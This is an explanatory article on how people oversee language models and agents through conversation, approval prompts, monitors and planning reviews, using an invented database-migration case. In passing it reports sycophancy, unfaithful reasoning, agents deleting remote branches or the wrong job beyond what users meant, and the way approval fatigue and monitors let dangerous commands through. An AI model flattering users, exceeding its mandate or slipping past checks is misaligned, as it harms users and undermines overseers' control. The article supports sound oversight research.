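# Questioning a language model before it acts: conversation as human oversight, how it fails and how to test it

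## What it means to oversee a language model by talking with it

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. People ask these models for recommendations on medical treatment, loans or software design, and increasingly let them carry out the decisions too. A person is still responsible for the result. In conversational oversight, that person, here called the overseer, questions the model and reasons with it before its recommendation or action takes effect. The overseer must be able to approve, change or stop the decision, not just question the model.

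*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human oversight" to mean any mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Conversation is a small part of human oversight, and it takes a rather different form when the model gives advice than when it acts.

When a language model only gives advice, a person decides what to do. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system offers a recommendation, possibly with an explanation, and the person weighs both against the facts of the case. Nothing happens unless she acts. An AI agent, by contrast, is a model connected by software to tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line, and it works through a task in many steps unless someone stops it. Many products make the agent pause for approval before certain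 steps, but by then the work is under way and the user can approve the next action with a single click. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user also has two jobs at once, since she wants the task finished and must judge whether each step is safe.

Take an invented case. A mail-order company runs an agent that looks after its servers. On a Thursday afternoon the agent asks the operations manager for leave to move the customer database to a new server tonight. Its request states that the old server's disk will be full within nine days, that traffic is lowest at two in the morning, that the move will take forty minutes and that a backup exists. The manager happens to know that the company has promised a large customer in Australia uninterrupted access tonight, a promise that appears in no file the agent can read. Nobody has checked whether the backup would actually restore. (If the model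 could only recommend the move, and an engineer had to carry it out, this would be a case of advice.)

### Where the model's answers come from

A model writes its answer one fragment (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. When the manager asks why the move has to happen tonight, the model produces its reply the same way, as new text that fits the question and everything above it. The reply may well be right, but it is not a record of how the agent settled on tonight.

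Training shapes which replies a model is likely to give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples and then refine it. One method of refinement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Raters prefer correct answers when they can recognize them, but they may also like answers that are fluent, confident or close to what they already think, and a rating does not distinguish between these reasons. Training can therefore encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user where the evidence does not warrant it. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards that depend on a verifiable result, but these help less with a question like whether tonight is a good night.

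Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without the intermediate step answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and correctly chose the coffee bean. The extra text tends to improve answers to hard problems and gives an overseer more to question. But the reasons in it may not be the ones that determined the output, in which case the chain of thought is called unfaithful.

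### Trusting too much and too little

An overseer over-relies on a model when she follows it and it is wrong, and under-relies on it when she rejects it and it is right. Both are failures of oversight, although under-reliance rarely gets attention. A manager who rejects every request from the agent will never approve a bad migration, but she will also block the good ones, and the disk will still be full in nine days.

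Automation bias is the tendency to trust machine output too readily. It is one cause of over-reliance, but a person can also over-rely for other reasons, such as having only four minutes to decide. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, makes an overseer discount any adviser who contradicts her. Fok and Weld describe how this affects the way people read explanations. If the factors in a system's explanation match a person's intuition, she feels confirmed, and if they clash with it, she often finds it easier to explain the difference away. The two biases can also push in the same direction. If the operations manager has wanted the new server for months and the model recommends it, both biases make her more likely to approve.

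### How conversation differs from the alternatives

The most common form of oversight for agents is the approval prompt, which asks the user for a yes or no before an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys the designs in use. Some products prompt on every action. Others ask the user to approve a whole plan or show the changes to a file, and the programming toolkit LangChain lets the user edit an action's parameters as well as approve or reject it. None of these options lets the user ask the agent a question. A manager who sees "Move customer database to new server?" can refuse, but the prompt itself gives her no way to find out what else depends on the old server.

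A prompt can also be accurate and still leave out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes cases in which every step is allowed but the sequence is not, so the pending action alone doesn't reveal the problem. In the database case, suppose that last week the agent gave an outside contractor access to the new server, with permission. Moving the database there is also permitted, but together the two steps give the contractor the customer records. An overseer will discover this if she thinks to ask who can log in to the new server. A better prompt could also reveal it, and the paper proposes one that compares the combined effect of the agent's steps with the user's original instructions. The advantage of conversation is that it can uncover problems the prompt's designer did not foresee.

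Some evidence suggests that a person's approval alone is a weak check on an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a study by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. Approval fatigue, in which people stop attending to what they approve, is one likely cause.

Reviewing finished output comes too late for some decisions. In one common pattern listed in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent acts and a person inspects the results before the work continues. This works well for a draft letter but poorly for the database, because by Friday morning customers will have placed orders on the new server, and going back would mean losing or merging them. Mitchell and colleagues add that AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that output review does not detect.

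Fixed explanations accompany a recommendation and do not change when the overseer is puzzled. Fok and Weld argue that such explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. In their example, a person can trace a highlighted path through a maze in seconds, but if the system only states that a path exists, she must believe it or solve the maze herself. They tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed this kind of check, and the person and the system together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. In the other 24, either there was no such gain or recommendations and confidence scores without explanations produced it too. Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, already knowing their theory, so the split may be less clear than it appears. Still, two of the five successes used interactive explanations,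 which is somewhat encouraging for conversation.

Some professionals want the same thing for simpler reasons. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) quotes a participant in an earlier study who worked on clinical decision support. The participant said that doctors dislike a system that explains how it reached a treatment recommendation and leaves them to accept or reject it, and that they need "more discussions about the output, rather than how you get there".

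Automatic monitoring removes the person from ordinary cases. A second program, often another language model, inspects the agent's actions and blocks or permits them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tend to offer such AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users cannot always control the guardrails. A monitor can check thousands of actions an hour, which is impossible through conversation, but it cannot take responsibility for the promise to the Australian customer. Monitoring and conversation combine reasonably well if the monitor decides when an action should wait for a person.

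### What a conversation can add

The most obvious benefit of talking with the model is that the overseer can get information she lacks. The manager can ask which services will stop during the forty minutes, or how long it would take to undo the move. This works only if the model has the information or can fetch it, the reply is accurate and includes anything that would change her mind, and she understands it in time to use it. A fluent reply is not evidence that these conditions are met, because models write false statements as fluently as true ones.

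The model can also learn from the person it is talking with. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) argues that research on dialogue has concentrated on persuasion, where one side tries to win, and should turn to inquiry, where both sides work towards a justified answer. In the paper's example, an assistant uses a user's budget and taste in weather to propose a beach resort in Dubai or one in Miami. The user prefers Miami. The assistant asks why and learns that she objects to labour practices in Dubai. It then plans the Miami trip and, ideally, can apply the same preference later. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how asking can reveal an objection that the assistant could not have worked out from her budget and taste in weather.

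According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), an agent needs such input when a decision calls for human authority, contextual judgement or a clearer statement of the user's intent. The overseer must have the missing knowledge, notice that it bears on the decision, and say it, which is harder when the request never mentions customers abroad. The recommendation must also change because of that knowledge. If the manager says she has a bad feeling about tonight and the agent immediately recommends next week instead, it has only endorsed her own opinion.

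Detecting errors requires the most from both the person and the model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out mathematically when questioning can justify accepting a claim that the person could not have established alone. They borrow from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The claim stays fixed throughout. In each round, the person chooses something to check, the model supplies the detail, and the person checks it. The person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails and accepts it once the passed checks add up to a threshold set in advance. If the allotted rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim.

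Questions that only ask for clarification do not count as evidence in this scheme, though they can help the questioner decide where to look. A check counts if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and she checks one at random against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J. With twenty requirements and a single conflict, a random check misses the conflict 95% of the time, and the schedule would have to pass 59 such checks before the chance of accepting a faulty one fell below 5%. Checking all twenty requirements would be quicker. A few spot checks are useful only when each has a good chance of finding the fault.

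More checking also makes it more likely that a true claim will be rejected, because every round gives it another chance to fail. Suppose the model answers adequately 98 times in 100 and the person checks correctly 98 times in 100. A true claim is then guaranteed only about a two-in-three chance of surviving ten rounds. How reliably people perform such checks is still an open question. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on difficult exam questions with a second model in the person's place, and the answers that passed without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

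The operations manager has to judge for herself whether going ahead tonight is worth the risk, because no check can settle that. But an engineer can check whether the backup restores by restoring it on a spare machine and comparing the customer records with the originals. The result would count as evidence, whereas the agent's reply that the backup is sound would not.

### What European law requires

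Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty, but only for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard, override or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which the Act mentions explicitly (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). The article does not require a conversation, but Fischer and colleagues present their taxonomy of questions, meant to make a decision-maker reflect on a machine's recommendation, as support for the oversight the Act requires.

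As of October 2026, the duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent that maintains a mail-order firm's servers would probably fall outside Article 14. Where the article does apply, it requires oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, but it does not specify which individual decisions a person should review.

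## Choosing which decisions to discuss before the model acts

An agent may take hundreds of actions on a single task, far too many for an overseer to discuss, and most of them do not warrant discussion. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's model, Claude, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Claude classified each action in isolation, so the estimate misses harmless steps that add up to a harmful one. Even so, the overseer mostly has to find a few important decisions among many trivial ones.

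### A way of sorting

It is best to sort kinds of action before the agent starts. An overseer who has to read every request to decide whether it deserves her attention has saved herself nothing. One workable procedure is this:

1. Work out how to undo the action. If someone can restore the earlier state within minutes, and would notice that it needed restoring, let the agent go ahead and keep a record.
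2. For everything else, estimate what a mistake would cost, including the cost to people outside the organisation. Set the expensive actions aside for discussion.
3. Consider what the overseer knows and the agent does not, such as a promise to a customer that appears in no file. If such knowledge could change a costly decision, discuss it however confident the model is.
4. Use the model's uncertainty to decide which of the remaining actions to discuss first.
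5. Now and then, discuss a decision picked at random from those that would have gone ahead.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends a similar division. Low-risk actions proceed automatically, risky ones need approval, and some are forbidden. It also recommends checkpoints, so that developers can undo mistakes and don't have to catch every problem in advance. Using checkpoints often takes less effort than a conversation, but someone has to notice the mistake, and only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

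A model's uncertainty is a useful but imperfect guide to which decisions to discuss. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) treated a long chain of thought as a sign of doubt and passed the questions with the longest chains to a human expert. On 500 hard mathematics problems, passing on 7.5% of the questions cut Qwen3's error rate on the rest from about 3% to about 1%. The roughly 38 questions passed on contained about nine of the model's fourteen errors. DeepSeek R1 also improved, but OpenAI's o3 did not, so the signal may not carry over from one model to another. Zellinger and Thomson also assumed that the expert answers every question instantly and correctly, whereas real overseers take time and make mistakes.

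The overseer wants to find the decisions that her involvement would improve. The model's doubt is also an imperfect guide to these, because the model can be confidently wrong about something she knows well. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) bases its sorting rule on this idea. It defines the value of support as the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output. Among the cases where help would have improved the result, the missed-support error is the share in which the agent acted alone. The paper proves that asking for help whenever the value of support exceeds a cut-off keeps this error under a chosen limit with the fewest requests.

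Nobody finds out whether help would have mattered unless the agent asks for it. The algorithm therefore asks for help in a small, random fraction of the cases below the cut-off, and uses the results to move the cut-off up or down. The procedure above includes random picks because an overseer who discusses only the decisions her rule selects will not learn what the rule misses.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method with three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. They compared it with letting each model decide when to seek help. With the missed-support error held equal, a score learned from the wording of the requests led to fewer calls for help than the models' own decisions in all twelve combinations of model and task. Using the models' own confidence gave erratic results and sometimes led to many more calls. The models were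 small or are now dated, and in the mathematics task a stronger reasoner stood in for the human collaborator. The result is still a reason not to let the agent decide when to seek help.

### When a conversation pays for itself

Kiyani and colleagues count every missed chance of help alike, but a bad e-mail to one person and a bad e-mail to every customer are very different mistakes. An expected-cost comparison takes this into account. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, *q* the chance that a conversation would reveal and correct the error, and *L* the loss it would prevent. Conversation has costs too. It takes time worth *c*, and with some probability *f* it persuades the overseer to stop a decision that was right, at a cost of *M*. The conversation is worth having if

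*p* × *q* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* + *c*.

Suppose an online shop's agent plans to e-mail a discount code to 20,000 customers and rearrange the products on the home page.

| | Send the discount code | Rearrange the home page |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is wrong (*p*) | 4% | 20% |
| Loss from an uncorrected error (*L*) | €15,000 | €50 |
| Chance that talking corrects it (*q*) | 50% | 50% |
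| Expected saving | €300 | €5 |
| Chance of stopping a right decision (*f*) | 2% | 2% |
| Cost of stopping it (*M*) | €300 | €10 |
| Expected cost of stopping it | about €6 | under €1 |
| Overseer's time (*c*) | €20 | €20 |
| Net result of talking | gain of about €274 | loss of about €15 |

A shop that used only the model's uncertainty to choose which decision to discuss would choose the wrong one. The agent is five times as likely to be wrong about the home page, but discussing that decision wastes money because anyone can put the products back.

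An overseer will have only a vague idea of *q*, so it helps to work out how large *q* must be for the conversation to be worthwhile. A conversation about the discount code must correct just over 4% of errors to break even, while one about the home page would lose money even if it corrected all of them. Private knowledge affects this calculation by raising *q*, and easy reversal by lowering *L*.

### Clarifying the goal

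A misunderstanding is easiest to clear up before the work begins, when it has not yet done any harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program), and the agent issued a command to delete the copies on the remote server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In both cases, one short question beforehand would have clarified what the user meant.

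In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

One question is not enough when someone asks for a whole website in a single sentence. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, designed a system that breaks such a request into small choices. A user might type that she wants a recipe-sharing platform. The system then works as follows:

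1. It drafts a tree of topics with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (speed, for example), business rules and user experience.
2. It takes the end points of the tree one at a time and asks the user to pick from or rank a few options. She can also answer that she does not care or does not know.
3. It condenses her answers into a short statement of what she prefers and adds this to a running record.
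4. It revises the rest of the tree to fit the record. If she has said that only staff will post recipes, it can drop the questions about moderating strangers.
5. When no open points remain, a model writes a requirements document, from which a coding agent can build the site.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues had language models write requirements documents for 37 test cases based on real websites. Each document represented what the user wanted and was hidden from the system. A language model played the user and answered the system's questions based on the hidden document. Another model then judged what share of the hidden requirements the system's finished document met.

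| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form chat | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, compares small choices with free-form chat for Gemini, the most favourable comparison available. Against the coding tool that asked nothing, the relative gain was 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude. With two of the three models, free-form chat produced a worse document than the coding tool that asked nothing. The coding tools differ from the chat set-up in other ways too, so the questions may not be the cause, but the result shows that conversation alone does not guarantee a better document. The format of the questions explains part of the gain over free-form chat. For the core functions, closed questions without the tree improved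 on free-form chat by 4.7%, and adding the tree brought the gain to 11.7%.

Zhou and colleagues also hired one person without expertise to work through ten cases with GPT-5, and the documents improved as the person answered more questions. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single participant. The simulated users had the advantage of a complete account of what they wanted, whereas many real people discover what they want only when they see something they dislike. Zhou and colleagues warn that an early misunderstanding in the running record can affect everything that follows, and they do not intend the method for safety-critical work.

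### Reviewing the plan

Once the goal is clear, the agent can set out the steps it plans to take. The overseer can still change any of them easily, and because she sees them together, she may notice a harmful combination. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This suggests that users read the plans, but it does not show that they catch more errors in them, because some of the rejections will be changes of mind.

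Some developers write the plan with the agent. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that they concentrate their supervision at this stage and use the drafting to expose assumptions and missing details. They specify both what the software should do and what it should not. Some have several agents work on the same plan, because a disagreement between them often points to a gap. Developers also refer back to the plan during the work. One described agents as "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

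That weakness is a problem for anyone who approves a plan and doesn't check the work that follows. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers often treat the plan as an accurate guide to what the agent does, and check it instead of the much longer code. This saves a lot of effort, but it works only if the agent keeps to the plan. An overseer who relies on it should at least have the agent stop and ask before departing from what she approved. The evidence for joint planning comes from developers' accounts of how they work, which are weaker evidence than a trial.

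### Interrupting the reasoning

An overseer can also step in while the model is still reasoning. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, built a prototype for this called Hippo. A second model divides DeepSeek R1's chain of thought into a tree of topics, which appears on the screen piece by piece. The user can edit, delete or add to any piece. Where the reasoning depends on something about the user, such as her budget, Hippo pauses and prompts her for it. DeepSeek R1 then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

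Sixteen participants used Hippo and a simpler version that showed the reasoning as ordinary editable text. They worked on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who resent the help. On seven-point scales, average ratings of control were 5.8 with Hippo and 4.2 with the simpler version. Ratings were also higher with Hippo for awareness of the model's assumptions (6.3 against 4.7) and confidence in the eventual decision (6.1 against 5.1). Pang and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction with the answer, useful insights or caution in reading it, but with so few participants they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Seven participants said Hippo made them more cautious, and seven said it made them less cautious.

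The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and dilemmas of this kind have no agreed answer to judge decisions by, so the rise in confidence is not obviously good. Editing the written reasoning can also help only to the extent that the reasoning shapes the answer.

Participants rarely changed anything in the tree unless Hippo stopped and asked them to. With the plain text, only four typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one participant explained, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." It seems an overseer needs to be shown where her knowledge matters. But stopping too often also causes problems. An early version of Hippo paused at every piece of reasoning and required too much attention, and one participant in the study said that a model seemed not very good if it kept checking with her.

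### Approving a single action

The last chance to intervene is the approval prompt, just before the agent acts. By then the user has often clicked "approve" many times and may have approval fatigue. Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of prompts, and its August 2026 article put the figure at 97%. A high rate by itself is weak evidence of inattention, because if 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97.

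The same article reports a controlled test, which is stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic screening blocked 89% of the same commands.

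The company published these results to justify making the automatic screening the default, and the testers were working in a test environment where they had little to lose. The danger could also be recognized from the commands themselves, which suits an automatic screen. The screen would do worse with an action that is dangerous only because of something the overseer knows. Even so, the result is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem, since about five in six testers let the command through when they were still fresh. They either did not read it or did not understand it, and a conversation could help only those who read it without understanding it.

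Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the 750th session. Over a similar span, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and 32% of interruptions did supply missing technical context or corrections, but another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. And interrupting is too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

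For most work, the overseer does better to focus on the goal and the plan. She can reserve approval of individual actions for the few that are irreversible, so that approval prompts are rare enough for her to notice.

### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue, more broadly and pessimistically, that overseeing agents gradually damages the abilities that oversight depends on. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can follow, so users turn to shortcuts. Users also get less practice at the work they hand over, which makes them worse at spotting the agent's mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that hasty approvals may feed back into training. If developers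 treat approval as a sign of success, models will learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will weaken oversight further.

The evidence on agents comes mostly from developers' accounts of their own work, in which they describe trusting the plan and complain that supervision is tedious. Other studies concern chatbots. One found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task that doesn't involve supervising actions. The research on lost vigilance and fading skills largely predates language models and covers settings such as computerised alerts for clinicians. It may well apply to agents, because the human limitations are the same, but none of this evidence shows that people who oversee agents for a year become worse at it. Anthropic's testers did become less attentive within a session, which supports the claim about attention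 but doesn't settle the claim about skill. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three opposing views. One is that the effects are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas the user of an agent has to authorise actions partway through a plan that is already running. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Experienced Claude Code users have changed their habits, which gives the adaptation view some support, although nobody has shown that these users catch more errors.

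Others expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that an explanation can also make people trust a wrong answer, and that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift or a lack of expertise. Finally, some expect human oversight to become unnecessary as training brings models' behaviour into line with what people want. Nobody has demonstrated this yet, and such training also carries over people's preference for fluent, agreeable answers.

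Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that fit well with discussing fewer decisions. An organisation can set in advance what the agent may do alone, and have it present related actions for review as a batch. The overseer can write down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, and regularly do some of the work without AI to stay in practice. She should not benefit when the agent's output is approved. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether she asks for more information as the stakes rise, because if she stops asking questions, she is probably no longer reviewing the agent's work. They acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

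This takes time, which organisations seldom plan for. Most of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found it demanding to supervise agents, even when their overall workload fell. The study recommends that managers count supervision as work and leave enough time for it.

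## Conducting the conversation step by step

Once a decision is worth discussing, the overseer needs to know what to ask and in what order. A sensible conversation has six steps:

1. Write down your own answer and your main reason before you see the model's. Otherwise it is hard to know afterwards what you would have thought without it.
2. Ask the model for its answer, its reasons and its confidence. Keep your own answer to yourself for now, because the model may agree with whatever opinion you show it.
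3. Find the exact point where the two answers part. You may disagree about a fact, a forecast or how much something matters. If the answers agree, compare the reasons.
4. Ask for evidence that someone can check outside the conversation, such as a log, a contract or a test.
5. Ask what would change the model's answer, and what would change yours. This shows which facts are worth checking.
6. Decide, and record why. Include what you checked and what you took on trust.

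The first step, in which the overseer states her own view, is awkward because an agent's request for approval already contains its recommendation. The software can prompt her for her view before it displays the request. If it doesn't, she can at least write her view down before she reads the agent's reasons.

### The evidence for each step

Writing down an answer first has the most direct experimental support, though the effect is small. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on three ways to make people think before they accept a machine's advice, one of which was to have them decide before seeing the recommendation. The techniques made people slightly better at disregarding wrong advice but did not significantly improve their performance on the task. Participants also liked them less than the ordinary designs. The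 participants were from the general public and had little at stake, so experienced professionals might respond differently.

The overseer risks becoming attached to what she has written. Miller cites a 2003 study by Rudolph in which trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their initial idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. This is a good reason to combine the first step with the fifth, although the trainees were testing their own ideas and not a model's.

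When an overseer asks a model what would change its answer, the model has to predict its own behaviour, and it may be wrong. The overseer can check by starting a fresh conversation, changing the fact the model named, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Researchers use a similar method to test whether a model's stated reasons produced its decision.

Asking for the model's confidence has weaker support. Kiyani and colleagues, for instance, got erratic results when they used models' own confidence to decide when to call for help. A reported confidence of 95% is most useful as a prompt to ask what could go wrong in the other 5%. The advice to hide one's own answer is based on research into sycophancy, in which experimenters give a model opposite opinions and compare its replies.

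Some indirect evidence supports locating the disagreement. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that show how the AI's reasoning differs from the answer a person would probably give. These improved participants' own decision-making skills more than ordinary one-sided explanations did, without reducing their accuracy. The system used a likely human answer, but an overseer who has written hers down can compare her actual answer with the model's. However, a person can become more skilled at a task without getting better at catching a model's mistakes. Deliberative AI, an experimental system, builds a whole discussion around the points of disagreement.

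The case for outside evidence rests mostly on reasoning, though the reasoning is strong. If the agent is wrong about the backup, its second message about it is likely to be wrong too. Fok and Weld's comparison of earlier experiments is consistent with this, since explanations helped when people could use them to verify the answer. The last step relies on accountability. An overseer who has to give her reasons must first know what they are, and a written record lets someone else judge them later. Nobody appears to have tested the six steps together.

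### Ten kinds of question

Fischer and colleagues sort the questions a decision-maker might consider into ten types. They started from a scheme for Socratic questioning, which teachers use to make students examine their own reasoning, and combined it with a bank of more than 50 questions that people ask about AI systems. In their design, a "reflection machine" would ask the decision-maker these questions, but she can just as well ask them herself. The right-hand column applies each type to the database case.

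| What the question is about | Example |
|---|---|
| Information about the case | When did anyone last measure the free space on the disk? |
| Relevance of the data | Why does it matter that traffic is lowest at two in the morning? |
| The wider dataset | Do the traffic records include customers abroad? |
| Whether the conclusion follows | If the disk fills in nine days, why move tonight? |
| Alternatives | Could the move wait until the weekend? |
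| The overseer's own assumptions | Do I favour this because I have wanted the new server for months? |
| What other people want | Which customers need access tonight? |
| Consequences | What do we lose if the backup fails? |
| Smaller changes that would help | Would deleting old log files give us another week? |
| How the model behaves | How much free space would have led the agent to recommend waiting? |

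She doesn't need to ask all ten. The question about whether the conclusion follows is often a good start, because a recommendation can rest on true facts that do not support it. The questions about other people and her own assumptions are more for her than for the agent, which does not know about the promise. A specialist whom Fischer and colleagues consulted noticed a similar limit, which is that many of the questions start from the available data and so are unlikely to point to something the data omits. Fischer and colleagues suggest adding a general question about whether anything relevant is missing.

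The taxonomy is a plausible checklist, but no one has yet shown that it improves decisions. Fischer and colleagues discussed it informally with an orthopaedic surgeon, an orthopaedic researcher and three education researchers, who thought it relevant. They leave its effect on decisions to future work. They also advise against having a language model write the questions, because its questions could be irrelevant or steer the person towards a bad decision.

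### A poor conversation and a better one

In the poor version of the Thursday afternoon conversation, the operations manager tells the agent that she has been looking forward to the new server, then asks whether it is safe to go ahead tonight. The agent says it is, because traffic will be low, the move will take only forty minutes and a backup exists. She asks if it is sure. It says it is confident and repeats the same three reasons at greater length. She approves the move.

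This conversation added nothing to the original request. The manager revealed the answer she wanted and then asked a yes-or-no question, so the easiest reply for the agent was to agree. When she asked whether it was sure, the agent said more about the backup but didn't test it. The promise to the Australian customer never came up because nothing in the exchange prompted her to think of it.

In the better version, she first writes herself a note: "Not tonight, because we promised Australia access. I'd reconsider if they could keep working during the move." She then asks the agent which of the next nine nights it would choose and how confident it is. The agent picks tonight with 95% confidence, citing low traffic and shrinking disk space. Because she has not mentioned Australia, the agent cannot be repeating her answer.

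She asks what will stop working during the forty minutes, and for whom. The agent answers that ordering and log-ins will stop for every customer. She can now see that they agree about the disk and the length of the move, but that the agent has treated low traffic as if it meant nobody important would be using the service, so she tells it about the promise.

Before choosing another date, she asks what evidence the agent has that the backup works. It cites a log entry showing that the backup finished at six that morning. This is evidence that a program ran, but not that anyone could recover the data. She asks an engineer to restore the backup on a spare machine, and he finds that every order since Monday is missing.

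Finally, she asks what would make the agent recommend waiting. It replies that it would wait if the disk had at least four days left and another quiet night was available, and that Sunday would be nearly as quiet as tonight. She checks the disk and the traffic records herself. She then postpones the move until Sunday, provided a new backup passes the same test. She records the promise and the faulty backup as her reasons, and notes that she will reconsider if the disk fills faster than expected.

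The agent's 95% did not affect the decision. The promise came from the manager, and the engineer found the fault in the backup. The agent provided the list of services and the alternative date, and its weak answer about the backup showed her what to test. The conversation may still have missed something important, because she never asked who can log in to the new server. If an outside contractor can, he will still get the customer records, but on Sunday instead of tonight.

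### When the model asks the questions

The manager did well because she knew what to ask. Some researchers have tried to make oversight depend less on this skill by having the system ask the questions. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) turned explanations into questions. In an example from Fischer and colleagues, the statement that a patient has the flu because of a headache becomes "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" The question gives the same information but leaves the reader to draw the conclusion.

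Danry and colleagues asked 204 participants to judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. One group received questions, another received ordinary causal explanations, and a third received no feedback. The group that received questions was significantly better at recognizing flawed statements than either other group. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, which gives the number of participants as 210, reports that the questions also made people more eager to verify information elsewhere.

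This early result is encouraging, but it does not yet show that such questions would help someone oversee a decision. The AI's judgements in the experiment were always correct, so its questions always pointed the right way. A mistaken system could ask a question that draws attention away from the real problem. The reported gain is also in catching flawed statements, and someone who simply became more suspicious of everything would catch more of these while also rejecting more sound ones.

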